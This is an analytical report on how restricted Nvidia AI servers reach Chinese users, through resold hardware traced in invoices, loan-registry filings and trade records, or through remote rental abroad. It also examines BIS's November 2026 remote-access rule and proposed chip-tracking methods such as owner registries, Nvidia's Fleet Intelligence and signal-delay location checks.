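Invoice records give more specific evidence about Sharetronic Data Technology, a Chinese company that sells and rents AI servers. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs* summarises the records, which Bloomberg obtained from China's State Taxation Administration. In May and June 2025, Sharetronic sold a Shenzhen subsidiary 276 Super Micro servers and 32 Dell servers for $92 million. That is about $299,000 per server, close to the $282,000 that Earthmade allegedly paid in early 2024.

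The invoices record a sale within one corporate group. They support the claim that Sharetronic had the servers, because faking the invoices would have risked trouble with the tax authorities and because the company used redacted versions in applications for bank loans. They do not name Sharetronic's outside supplier.

They don't name the chips either, so Bloomberg worked from the server models. Super Micro's product page lists the H100 and H200 for its model. Dell's model can also take chips from AMD and Intel, or Nvidia's H20, a much slower accelerator made for the Chinese market. All of these needed a US licence by the date of the invoices. But the servers may have entered China months before the invoiced sales, and Washington restricted the H20 only in April 2025. The 32 Dell servers may have been legal if they held H20s and arrived before then, but this doubt doesn't apply to the 276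 Super Micro machines.

Tom's Hardware considers old stock unlikely because Super Micro and Dell first shipped these models well after the 2022 controls. The argument is strong for the H100 but weaker for the H800, which may fit the same servers and which Chinese companies could buy until late 2023. Even so, it would be odd for hundreds of these machines to go unsold for eighteen months and then sell at full price.

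Sharetronic said that all its equipment came from "legal and compliant channels" and that it had no business relationship with Super Micro. It declined to name its suppliers. Dell said it had no record of the alleged sales. Both companies could be telling the truth if the equipment reached Sharetronic through a chain of resellers, as the Houston chips did on their way from Lenovo to Shenzhen.

In July 2025 the Financial Times used sales contracts, company filings and interviews to document about $1 billion of trade in restricted Nvidia hardware over roughly three months. At Sharetronic's average price, that would buy about 3,300 servers, or fewer if many were newer models. A contract records what the parties agreed, so the seller may still have had to find the goods. A server that passes through three traders before it reaches a data centre can also generate three contracts, so adding up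 contracts without matching them to deliveries could count its value three times.

Liu's *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry* describes a $120 million order by an electric appliance company in eastern China for 300 servers, each with eight H100s. Like the Florida property firm, an appliance maker is an unlikely user of 2,400 accelerators. The price is $400,000 a server, about 40 per cent above Earthmade's. The premium is a sign that the chips were scarce in China, although it may also cover support that Nvidia refuses to provide for restricted products.

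### Old stock, permitted models and phantom offers

The simplest innocent explanation for a restricted chip in China is that it arrived before the restriction. After examining hundreds of tender documents, Reuters reported in April 2024 that ten Chinese entities had acquired advanced Nvidia chips in servers made by Super Micro, Dell and Gigabyte. Suppliers fulfilled the tenders, worth about $10,000 to $259,000 each, between 20 November 2023 and 28 February 2024, just after the tighter rules took effect. Reuters could not determine whether the sellers had bought the goods before the rules changed. Thubron reports that Nvidia said the tenders specified products available before the restrictions and were a "negligible fraction" of its worldwide sales.

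Nvidia's explanation was reasonable for small orders filled within weeks of the new rule, but it becomes less plausible as time passes. By 2025 an unused H800 in China was at least a year old, and nobody could ever have lawfully shipped a new H100 there without a licence. A second-hand A100 could still be legal, because Nvidia had sold that model in China before October 2022. C4ADS's four A100s may be legal second-hand chips.

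Since January 2026, an H200 server in a Chinese tender or invoice could have been imported under a licence, so an observer needs to know when it left the maker. Tenders that ask only for a certain amount of computing power are even harder to interpret. According to Chinese government statements, one Xinjiang data centre has 24,000 petaflops of computing power, or 24 quintillion operations a second. Tom's Hardware equates this with about 12,000 H100s, which is correct if the officials counted operations on 8-bit numbers. If they counted 16-bit operations, the figure would mean about 24,000 H100s, or a larger number of slower Chinese chips.

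Advertisements are the least reliable of these sources. A broker can offer 50 servers he doesn't have, hoping to find them once a customer has paid a deposit. If five brokers advertise the same 50 servers, adding up their offers gives 250, when there are at most 50 and possibly none. A photograph helps only if it shows a serial number that the manufacturer can check, and even then the seller could have copied the number from another machine. Asking prices are more useful than quantities because brokers who want a deal have to stay near the market price.

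### Twenty-two servers from Singapore

In January 2025 the company Shanghai Longjie Yaoteng pledged 193 servers as security for financing. Chinese law requires companies to report certain details of such contracts to a database run by the central bank's credit agency. Bloomberg found the servers listed there and published its trace in November 2026. El Financiero's *Empresa de Alice Huang tenía chips Nvidia prohibidos en China* (2026) gives a detailed account in Spanish.

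Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed chief executive, founded Longjie's parent, Shanghai Longteng Intelligent Computing, about a decade ago and gave up her shares in 2017. Huang Yu, whom The Information has identified as her sister, then held a majority until January 2026, so she controlled the company when it pledged the servers. The servers were in the Yangtze River Delta Project, a vast data-centre development in Shanghai, and the filings valued them at 485 million yuan ($73 million).

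The reporters could identify the makers of all 193 machines. ServerNews, a Russian technology site, adds the Gigabyte machines to El Financiero's account.

| Maker | Servers | Accelerators | What the maker's side disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dell | 22 | H800 | A person familiar with the sale named Aperia as the buyer |
| Super Micro | 52 | H100 or H200 | The company said it had sold them lawfully, but not to whom |
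| Gigabyte | 119 | Not established | Nothing about the original buyer |

Bloomberg gave the Dell machines' serial numbers to someone familiar with the transaction, who confirmed that Dell had sold the machines to Aperia Cloud Services, then an official Nvidia cloud partner in Singapore. Aperia's chief executive is awaiting trial there on charges of defrauding server makers. He has pleaded not guilty, and Aperia has denied wrongdoing. Dell did not publicly confirm the serial numbers. It said it had cut Aperia off in February 2025 because it was worried about diversion, according to Business Today. The 22 servers are therefore linked to Aperia by one anonymous source and to Shanghai by a borrower's own filing.

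The serial numbers mattered more for these 22 servers than for the rest, because the H800 is the only model in the batch that Nvidia designed for China. A filing that listed only "22 Dell servers, H800" would have suggested old stock. The first buyer was in Singapore, so the servers must have gone through at least one more transfer before reaching Longjie. If they entered China before the late-2023 rule took effect, the H800s may not have needed a licence. The date of Dell's sale would settle the question, but the published accounts do not give it.

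Nobody has published how the servers got from Aperia to Longjie. Aperia may have sold them directly or through several traders, and they may have entered China from Malaysia, Hong Kong or somewhere else. The filings don't show who arranged the purchase, what Longjie paid, or whether Alice Huang was involved. They do show that the servers had arrived by January 2025, a month before Singaporean police raided Aperia. The evidence was in a Chinese government database for about 22 months before Bloomberg reported it.

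Most of the 119 Gigabyte servers almost certainly held accelerators too, judging by the $73 million valuation. If they had been ordinary machines worth $10,000 each, the other 74 servers would have had to be worth about $970,000 each, more than twice any plausible price for servers with H100s or H800s.

Longteng's group also had more hardware than it pledged in January 2025. ServerNews reports that a subsidiary bought "computing servers" worth 747 million yuan in May and June 2024 and installed them at the same site. At the average value of the pledged machines, that would be about 300 servers. The documents don't list the models or suppliers, and some of these servers may be among the 193 pledged.

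### More filings from the same registry

Three weeks later the New York Times used the same registry to identify nearly 400 servers at companies with ties to Alice Huang, in Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui province. The filings do not mention Nvidia, but they list serial numbers for "AI high-performance servers" or "modules", which reporters looked up on the websites of Super Micro and Gigabyte, according to The Straits Times' *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026). Most of the servers held H100 or H200 chips, and 28 held Blackwell chips.

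Gigabyte's site also gave warranty dates, and for most of the H100 and H200 servers the warranties began between March 2024 and August 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *3 China companies linked to Alice Huang procured 400 Nvidia AI servers*. Those dates rule out the two main innocent explanations, because the servers were sold too late to be stock from before the 2022 and 2023 rules and too early to have arrived under the H200 licences of 2026. When they entered China is still unknown.

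Jiangsu Lettall Electronic, a listed company, bought the 28 Blackwell servers from a Chinese supplier, Yixing Zhihui Information Technology, for nearly $15 million, or about $530,000 each. Investigators in China could ask the supplier where it got them, but American investigators would have to trace them from the manufacturer.

Reuters examined dozens of filings and found up to 764 servers and modules worth $270 million, but could not establish that they contained banned chips. The Korea Times' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 mil. in AI servers in China* (2026) describes one lease for 128 servers with eight graphics processors each and total computing power of "989 PFLOPs". That is about 966 trillion operations a second per chip, close to the H100's 989 trillion. The match is exact if whoever wrote the filing converted trillions to quadrillions by dividing by 1,024 instead of 1,000,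 as computer engineers often do. The H200 and H800 have the same speed as the H100 on 16-bit numbers, so the figure fits all three chips, including the H800, which was once legal to export to China.

Another rough check is the networking inventory at the Shanghai site, which lists more than 10,000 Nvidia ConnectX-7 cards, used to connect servers into clusters. Large clusters commonly have one card per accelerator, so 10,000 cards would be enough for about 1,250 eight-chip servers. Century Litong, the main borrower in Reuters' records, had leased only 512. The cards are easier to count than unnamed chips, but they may be spares or serve other machines.

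The three newsrooms' totals overlap, so they cannot be added together. Longjie appears in both Bloomberg's and the New York Times' reporting, and Wuhu Century Longteng in both the New York Times' and Reuters'. Reuters' total covers financing arrangements, which may not each represent a separate purchase. All three totals also leave out companies that pay cash, because hardware enters these records only when someone borrows against it or leases it.

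Reporters could not trace the sale of the 72-chip rack, and Gigabyte refused to tell Bloomberg who had bought it or when. Within three days of the story, as its shares fell nearly 6 per cent, Gigabyte traced the sale to a Malaysian customer, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. It did not know how the rack had reached Shanghai, and said it required customers to promise in writing not to divert its servers. Because Gigabyte confirmed the sale, the evidence for the rack's first destination is stronger than for the 22 Dell servers.

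### Looking for the border crossing

Trade data can sometimes show part of a shipping route that loan filings leave out. Shanghai Kezhan, another company at the Yangtze River Delta site, pledged 32 servers with H200s. The filing gave model names with a Gigabyte prefix but no serial numbers, so reporters could not trace the machines. But records compiled by Big Trade Data show that Kezhan received an $11 million air shipment from Malaysia in May 2025, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang*.

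The papers described the goods as "storage chassis", the housings for data-storage equipment. But the tariff code, 8471.50, covers computing servers, and each unit cost $264,108, which is too much for a storage chassis but plausible for a server with H100s or H200s. The total implies about 42 units. Some may be among the 32 that Kezhan pledged, but nobody can tell without serial numbers. The shipment would have been harder to find if the exporter had also used the wrong tariff code, though the price would still have looked strange.

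C4ADS searched for such consignments more systematically. It identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia hardware that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, which is roughly the price of one AI server. Sharetronic's invoices for two months add up to almost seven times the total. C4ADS could count only consignments whose records named the chips, and the gap shows how much such records miss. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the number of diverted chips.

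Some traces join a trade record to a procurement record through a company that appears in both. The New York Times followed hardware from the network of Inspur, the blacklisted Chinese server maker, to an electronics manufacturer in Malaysia. That manufacturer had been shipping unlabelled but expensive servers to a new Chinese firm, Maginfra, which has supplied high-performance computers to universities and state-owned companies, according to The Indian Express' *How a blacklisted Chinese tech giant kept buying America's best AI chips*. This suggests that the servers from Malaysia reached those customers, but Maginfra could have supplied them with other machines. Confirming the link would require the serial number of a server at one of the universities.

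### If the records close

All of this depends on documents that Chinese institutions publish for their own reasons. Tenders let suppliers compete, and the credit registry lets a bank see whether a borrower has already pledged the same machine. Closing either would do Chinese companies some harm, but officials could block only foreign users. CNKI, China's main academic database, similarly cut off many foreign universities from its dissertations and statistical yearbooks in 2023.

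Buyers can also keep publishing records but omit the details that help trace chips. Costello found that procurement records often disguised American accelerators inside "domestic" Chinese servers, and Sharetronic redacted the invoices it submitted to the credit agency. Kezhan's filing shows how much a missing serial number matters. Lenders have a reason to resist such omissions, because a bank will have trouble seizing collateral it cannot identify. But the registry could reveal serial numbers only to lenders, and borrowers can now see from press coverage in November 2026 that reporters are reading the filings.

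Researchers can keep access to old notices by saving copies. C4ADS keeps the procurement documents behind its counts and shares them on request, and Exovera, Burgiss's employer, sells access to the records he cites. New notices are a harder problem. If Nvidia's name became rarer in military tenders next year, the PLA might be buying fewer American chips or describing them differently, and an outsider could not tell which from the tenders alone.

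## Chips that stay abroad and are used remotely from China

A Chinese company that rents Nvidia accelerators in Malaysia or Indonesia leaves fewer traces in China than one that buys them. It doesn't own the machines, so it cannot pledge them to a Chinese lender, and no Chinese supplier invoices it for them. Its engineers log in over the internet, upload data, run their programs and download the results. They can download a trained model to China within an hour while the server stays abroad.

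An inspector could visit that server every month, check its serial number and find nothing wrong, because the neocloud would be operating it at the address on its end-user statement. But the neocloud's customers can change in an afternoon while the server stays in place, so confirming where a chip is does not establish who uses it.

### Records of who uses a chip

Private companies hold almost all the evidence of use.

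| Record | Who holds it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Lease for floor space and power | Data-centre operator, neocloud | Who rents the machines inside |
| Customer contract | Neocloud, customer | Whether the customer resells the capacity or works for someone else |
| Bills and payments | Neocloud, banks | Who owns the company that pays |
| Loan documents | Lenders | Whether the customer named to the lender still uses the chips |
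| Login and usage logs | Neocloud | Who is behind an account, and often what it ran |
| Network traffic | Data-centre operator, telecoms carriers | The content, if the customer encrypts it |

Network traffic is of limited use for detecting remote training from China, because training a model takes a great deal of computing but little communication with the outside world. A training set of 60 terabytes, roughly 15 trillion words and word fragments, takes about 13 hours to send over a 10-gigabit line. The finished model might be one terabyte and take 13 minutes to download. A customer could also carry the data on hard drives or connect through an office in Singapore.

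Usage logs are also limited, because neoclouds often rent out whole servers on which customers install their own software. The neocloud then knows which machines it has assigned to each account and how heavily they are used, but it may not know what the customer is computing.

### INF Tech's racks in Jakarta

INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health, gained access to about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* summarises the Wall Street Journal investigation that documented the arrangement.

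Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, the Californian server maker that also supplied Megaspeed. Aivres sold 32 GB200 racks, each with 72 chips, to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million, or about $43,000 a chip. That is close to what Megaspeed's subsidiary agreed to pay for a similar model, so the price included no smuggling premium that might have attracted attention. Indosat had installed the racks at its Jakarta site by October 2025.

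Indosat bought the racks only after it had a customer. People familiar with the deal told the Journal that Aivres, the server maker, had found that customer, which means Aivres knew who would use the chips before it shipped them. Representatives of Fudan University in Shanghai, where INF Tech's founder heads an AI institute, reportedly joined the negotiations, but INF Tech signed the contract, so the contract alone would not have shown what interest the university had in the deal.

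Nvidia said its compliance team had evaluated and cleared its partners before they received shipments. INF Tech said it did no military research and complied with US export controls. Indosat's chief executive, Vikram Sinha, said all foreign customers, whether American or Chinese, went through the same regulation.

### Alibaba and the Malaysian data centres

The evidence that Alibaba used Megaspeed comes from contract documents Reuters obtained, which list advance payments from Alibaba's Singaporean subsidiary. The payments are good evidence that Alibaba intended to use Megaspeed's chips, but they don't show how many it used, or for what.

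The reports about Alibaba and Company-1 in the Super Micro case concern servers in China, which Alibaba denies receiving. Renting the same server models in Malaysia broke no rule that BIS was then publicly applying to cloud services.

*Nvidia row*, a November 2026 New York Times report by Swanson, Krolik and Mozur, described a data centre called A201 in southern Malaysia. Bitdeer, a Singaporean company, plans to open it in 2027 with hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia servers and supply the computing power to a Chinese technology company. One person close to the matter said the customer was Tencent, according to Hindustan Times' *Howard Lutnick pushed for ease in curbs on US AI chips rule*.

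Nvidia's accounts barely show how common such arrangements are, because chips bought by a neocloud count as sales to the neocloud, whoever rents them. Nvidia reported $12.4 billion of revenue from China in the six months to 26 July 2026, or 7 per cent of its total. Culper Research estimated that more than 20 per cent of the previous fiscal year's revenue was connected with the Chinese market, according to Báo Mới's *Gần 12 tỷ USD đơn hàng chip Nvidia*. Culper is a short seller, which profits if Nvidia's shares fall, and the two figures cover different periods. But James Chai, a researcher at the ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, also attributes the enormous size of Southeast Asia's data centres to Chinese demand.

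### Whether renting was legal

BIS advised in January 2009 that its export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity remotely, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It reasoned that the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. On that view, US law controlled the shipment of the racks to Jakarta but not INF Tech's remote use of them, and lawyers told the Journal that the deal was legal.

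In November 2026 BIS changed its position, saying that its rules already covered some of these arrangements. Since 2023 the rules had required a licence to ship advanced chips abroad "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now says this included chips for a data centre where such a company was the main remote user, with more than 50 per cent of the computing power. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments "contestable". WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over cloud access but that Congress never passed. It is hard to see why BIS wanted the bill if it already had that power.

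*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) explains that, under BIS's May 2026 guidance, genuine data-centre operators need not stop using installed chips, provided their activities are consistent with the export regulations. The guidance was not much help to operators, because it left open whether renting to Chinese companies was consistent with the regulations.

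Whether the INF Tech shipment needed a licence under BIS's new reading may depend on what counts as the data centre. If it is the 32 racks, INF Tech was apparently the only user, and the shipment needed a licence. If it is Indosat's whole Jakarta site, INF Tech's share could be below half. For Alibaba, the calculation would require knowing its share of each Megaspeed site.

### The threshold of 12 million TPP

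The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 controls large rentals directly. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they are going to a data centre outside the United States that gives or will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP. The same applies to access for companies from Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo, which include Russia and Iran. BIS will decide applications case by case.

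For the H100, with a TPP of about 15,832, the number of chips that reaches the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96,

so 757 fall just short and 758 exceed it. That is 95 servers of eight, which would draw just under one megawatt before cooling. In May 2025, BIS had told exporters to look closely at data centres above ten megawatts.

Fewer of the newer chips are needed to reach the threshold. The National Law Review calculates that five GB200 racks or four GB300 racks are enough. INF Tech's 32 racks total about 83 million TPP, nearly seven times the threshold. At the price Indosat paid, five racks would cost less than $16 million.

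| Arrangement | Status when made | Under the new control |
|---|---|---|
| INF Tech in Jakarta, 2025 | Lawful according to lawyers; open to challenge on BIS's new reading | Licence needed to continue |
| Alibaba's advance payments to Megaspeed, 2024–25 | Renting was lawful on BIS's earlier advice | Licence needed if access exceeds the threshold |
| A201, due to open in 2027 | The New York Times described the plan as legal | Licence almost certainly needed, given the planned spending |

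The total covers "linked data centres", which share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole. Suppose a neocloud rents a Chinese company 400 H100s in Johor and another 400 in Jakarta. Each site supplies about 6.3 million TPP. If the sites work as one, the total is 12.7 million and the neocloud needs a licence, but it doesn't need one if they are independent. Telling which is the case requires knowing how the operator has configured its network.

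The test depends on where the customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered, so a Singaporean subsidiary of a Shanghai company counts as Chinese. It also covers indirect access. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives the example of a customer that trains models for a restricted company. Sellers must find out whether the data centre's customers are under Chinese ownership or control. BIS included control to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings or spin-offs. Megaspeed, which a Chinese gaming company split off in 2023, shows why BIS might worry about spin-offs.

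The rule can apply to chips that are already installed abroad. If an operator starts renting more than the threshold to Chinese companies, BIS treats the change as a transfer within the country, so the operator needs a licence even if it had no part in importing the chips. American-owned operators abroad need one too. The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because their chips have not been exported, so a Chinese company could rent 10,000 H100s in Virginia without triggering it.

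Operators that already provided such services must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face future export restrictions. BIS does not define the "significant" volumes of computing power it refers to here, but it probably means the same threshold. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says it is unclear which existing arrangements qualify. Applying could also be risky, because BIS wants companies that broke the 2023 rule, as the agency now interprets it, to report themselves. An operator whose main customer is Chinese would have to describe an arrangement that BIS may already consider illegal.

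Commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products, services or content in places such as online shops and social media apps, are exempt. BIS considers them less of a security threat. To qualify, a system must do nothing else, and the exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. Systems that use generative models do not qualify, according to The Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026). A customer could switch the same servers from ranking videos to training a language model, and a neocloud that rents out whole machines might not notice.

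### What an exporter or BIS could observe

A server maker knows how many chips it has sold to a data centre. If the site and any linked sites hold fewer than 758 H100s in total, their operator cannot have crossed the threshold. At a larger site with *N* H100s, the operator crosses it once Chinese customers have access to more than 757.96/*N* of the chips, which is 7.6 per cent at a site with 10,000.

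Other tests in use are much looser. Nvidia requires neoclouds to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China, so a site with 10,000 H100s could rent about 4,900 of them to Chinese companies, assuming all customers paid the same price. That would be more than six times the threshold, but it would also pass BIS's 50 per cent test under the older rule.

BIS therefore expects exporters to obtain details of the data centre's checks on its customers and to be able to produce them. If the data centre refuses or cannot supply enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a forbidden use, unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping. Missing information is now a reason to stop a sale, which it was not for Lenovo or Dell in the earlier cases. The exporter can still be misled if the data centre lies or if a customer lies to the data centre.

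The seller's checks also take place before delivery. According to The National Law Review (2026), an exporter shipping without a licence must tell the recipient that a later change to restricted use needs BIS's approval. After delivery, the operator is the party most likely to know of a change, but it has a financial reason not to report one. Taking on a new customer also creates no customs entry.

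BIS will receive monthly reports on exempt shipments to American-owned recipients in the five higher-risk countries, including the quantity, the TPP and any additional end users. It could add up the shipments to find sites above the threshold, but nearly every commercial AI data centre would be above it. To learn who rents the chips, BIS would need customer contracts and account records. It could demand them, using its control over future supplies as leverage, or ask the host government for help.

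How BIS counts access is uncertain when a site has several Chinese customers. If one rents 500 H100s and another rents 300, WilmerHale's description suggests that BIS adds their access together, which would make 12.7 million TPP. But the rule's introduction refers to access for "an entity", which could mean that BIS counts each customer separately. Under that reading, an operator could serve many Chinese companies with 750 H100s each.

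The threshold also depends on the combined speed of the rented chips, regardless of how long they are rented. A company that rents 700 H100s for a year stays below it while using 6.1 million chip-hours, but one that rents 1,000 for a month exceeds it while using only 730,000. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its December 2024 model, V3, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which match the H100's speed on 16-bit numbers. The company renting 700 H100s could therefore do a run of that size twice in a year, although leading developers now use far more computing power.

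### The arguments over the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argues that advanced models could help China's military and intelligence services with weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation, wherever the chips that trained them are located. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), presents the rule as closing a way around the existing limits on shipments. The case for treating remote use and shipments consistently is strong, because under the old system INF Tech could not have bought one GB200 rack for its Shanghai office but could use 32 in Jakarta.

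Supporters also worry that Beijing can compel any Chinese company to cooperate with the state, so a customer's promise to do only civilian work offers limited protection. An operator cannot easily check whether the customer keeps that promise after downloading the model.

Law firms that advise the industry object most to the rule's reach and to BIS's account of the past. Suppliers and operators now have to investigate their customers' customers, but their existing contracts may not entitle them to the information. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has clear legal authority for the whole rule. The firm also notes that the threshold is low, at less than half the 26.9 million TPP a year that a customer could have bought without a licence under the abandoned Diffusion Rule. Companies can submit comments until 19 January 2027, but the rule already applies.

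Malaysia attracted RM123.5 billion of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, and Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, reports that the rule may endanger projects that depend on Chinese customers. Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, reports that bankers had already put about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres on hold. That report came out two days before BIS released the rule, so the smuggling investigations and fear of new restrictions had probably already held up some of the financing.

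American officials disagreed too. The Commerce Department issued the rule, but its text came from the Treasury and the National Security Council. The New York Times reported that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had favoured a less strict version. Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm he used to lead and his sons now run, had acted as sales agent for a Bitdeer share offering of up to $1 billion. The newspaper found no evidence that Cantor's investments had influenced him, and the Commerce Department says he has complied with his ethics agreements.

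Restricting rentals could also make chips harder to trace. The National Law Review asks why anyone would divert chips to China when they could apparently sell computing power there lawfully. If BIS refuses most licences, some customers who would have rented in Johor may pay smugglers instead, whereas Nvidia could at least count the chips in Megaspeed's data centres. If BIS grants many licences, it will learn the users' names, but Chinese companies will keep much of the access that the rule's supporters want to end.

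The United States can also still put pressure on companies that host chips outside China. After it put Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, on its trade blacklist, the data-centre company DayOne cut ties with Speedmatrix, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). A data-centre operator can end a lease and switch off the power, which nobody outside China can do to a server in Shenzhen. But the customer keeps any model it has already downloaded, and the machines have to be traced again after they move.

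## Serial numbers, software and location checks on the chips themselves

Newer accelerators can prove their identity over a network, a process called attestation. Each chip contains a secret cryptographic key, which it uses to sign messages that nobody without the key can forge. A supplier or government can therefore check a chip remotely without relying on the buyer's paperwork, but only while the chip is switched on and connected.

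Companies and researchers have proposed or tried four ways to track chips. A registry records who owns each chip, and monitoring software reports a chip's condition to its maker. A signal-delay check gives a maximum distance to the chip, and a tracker in the packaging shows where the box goes.

### A registry of owners

No government keeps a list of who currently owns each chip. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose that BIS keep one. They want it to include chips that change owners abroad, but resellers and foreign governments would have to cooperate, and some may not.

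A registry records only what an owner last reported, so it does not detect a chip that someone moves without reporting it. But it makes a chip much easier to trace once somebody finds it. Gigabyte took up to three days to link the GB300 rack found in Shanghai to a Malaysian customer, whereas an official with a registry could have looked up the buyer in minutes. Someone would still have had to read the Chinese filing that listed the rack's serial number.

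Avellar and Grunewald also suggest that BIS pick serial numbers at random and give the chips' owners 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby American embassy or consulate, using an established courier. Staff would check the chips and return them. A late or missing chip would lead to an investigation or a site visit.

If 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 imported chips had been missing, seven random requests would have had a 96 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

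Data centres already replace faulty chips. One study that Avellar and Grunewald cite followed 1,056 A100s and H100s and found that the operator replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. The burden would be greater with GB200 racks, where several chips share a liquid-cooled board. Embassy staff would also need training to spot replicas and genuine chips that carry another chip's label.

A registry's value depends on who can read it. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has urged Nvidia to disclose which companies buy its chips, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. A database open only to BIS would not help a Malaysian customs officer inspecting a shipment.

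### Fleet Intelligence

Fleet Intelligence is Nvidia's software for monitoring large numbers of accelerators. A customer installs a small program on each server, and the program sends readings to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. According to Nvidia's May 2026 description, the readings include power use, temperature, utilisation, faults and software configuration. The customer sees them on a dashboard and can download reports. The program cannot change a machine's settings, and Nvidia has published its source code so that customers can check what it sends.

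On Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, the software also collects signed measurements of the chip's configuration. Daily or on request, a separate Nvidia service compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. The H100 and H200 can use the monitoring service but not this check. The A100 is not on the list of supported chips.

Nvidia presented the service in December 2025 as optional and customer-installed, and said its chips had no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. On 30 November 2026, a day before lawmakers questioned Jensen Huang in private, the company announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use it. These neoclouds will use the tool to "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits", according to the announcement as quoted in Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before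 Huang's testimony*. Nvidia will hold the data continuously, but the wording suggests that BIS will see it when it audits a customer, not through a live feed.

Nvidia has not explained how the tool will establish location. Its May description mentions only "compute zones", groups of machines enrolled at the same site. If auditors relied on those groupings alone, they would again be depending on what the buyer declares. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), from a minor business site, describes a method that combines server data and signal delay. That fits Avellar and Grunewald's account, in which Nvidia is developing a delay check that uses its own servers and will reportedly start with Blackwell chips.

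Nvidia has not given a start date for the requirement, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). It has also not disclosed the penalty for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. A November report, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, says that cloud companies in the region must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. Nvidia could therefore withhold that status, which both Aperia and Megaspeed had, from companies that refuse.

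Fleet Intelligence currently covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Megaspeed alone imported more than that. The figure is also hard to reconcile with Huang's past claims that Nvidia tracked every chip, which Senator Warren cited against him at the December hearing, Business Today reports. Under oath, Huang said Nvidia had deployed Fleet Intelligence "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling", according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

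The dashboard shows only machines whose chips someone has enrolled, according to Nvidia's *User Interface Guide*. A smuggler's customer in Shenzhen has no reason to enrol them. Nvidia will therefore learn most from machines missing from the dashboard, and it needs sales records showing how many to expect at each site to notice them. If an enrolled chip did turn up in China, Nvidia could not use the software to switch it off but could probably work out how it got there, Tom's Hardware suggests.

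### Distance from signal delay

Satellite positioning works badly for checking a chip's location. The signals often cannot pass through data-centre walls, and an owner could feed the receiver false signals, according to AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. Researchers have therefore concentrated on measuring how long a chip takes to answer a message. In 2024, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, described this as the most promising approach.

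The checker runs a "landmark", a trusted server at a known location. The landmark sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its key and sends it back, and the landmark records the time taken. The signature identifies the chip, and because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the reply in advance.

A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond. If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 200*t* km in both directions, so the distance *d* between the landmark and the chip satisfies

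*d* ≤ 200*t* / 2 = 100*t* km.

Suppose a neocloud declares that an H100 is in Kuala Lumpur, and a landmark elsewhere in the city receives the chip's reply after 4 milliseconds. The chip must be within 400 km of the landmark. It could be in Johor or Singapore, each about 300 km away, but not on the southern Chinese island of Hainan, nearly 1,900 km away. It also cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds.

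| Fastest answer to a Kuala Lumpur landmark | Greatest possible distance | What the answer establishes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | The chip is in or near Kuala Lumpur |
| 4 ms | 400 km | It may be in Singapore, but not in mainland China |
| 18 ms | 1,800 km | It is still too close to be on Hainan or the mainland |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | It may be in Kuala Lumpur or Shenzhen |

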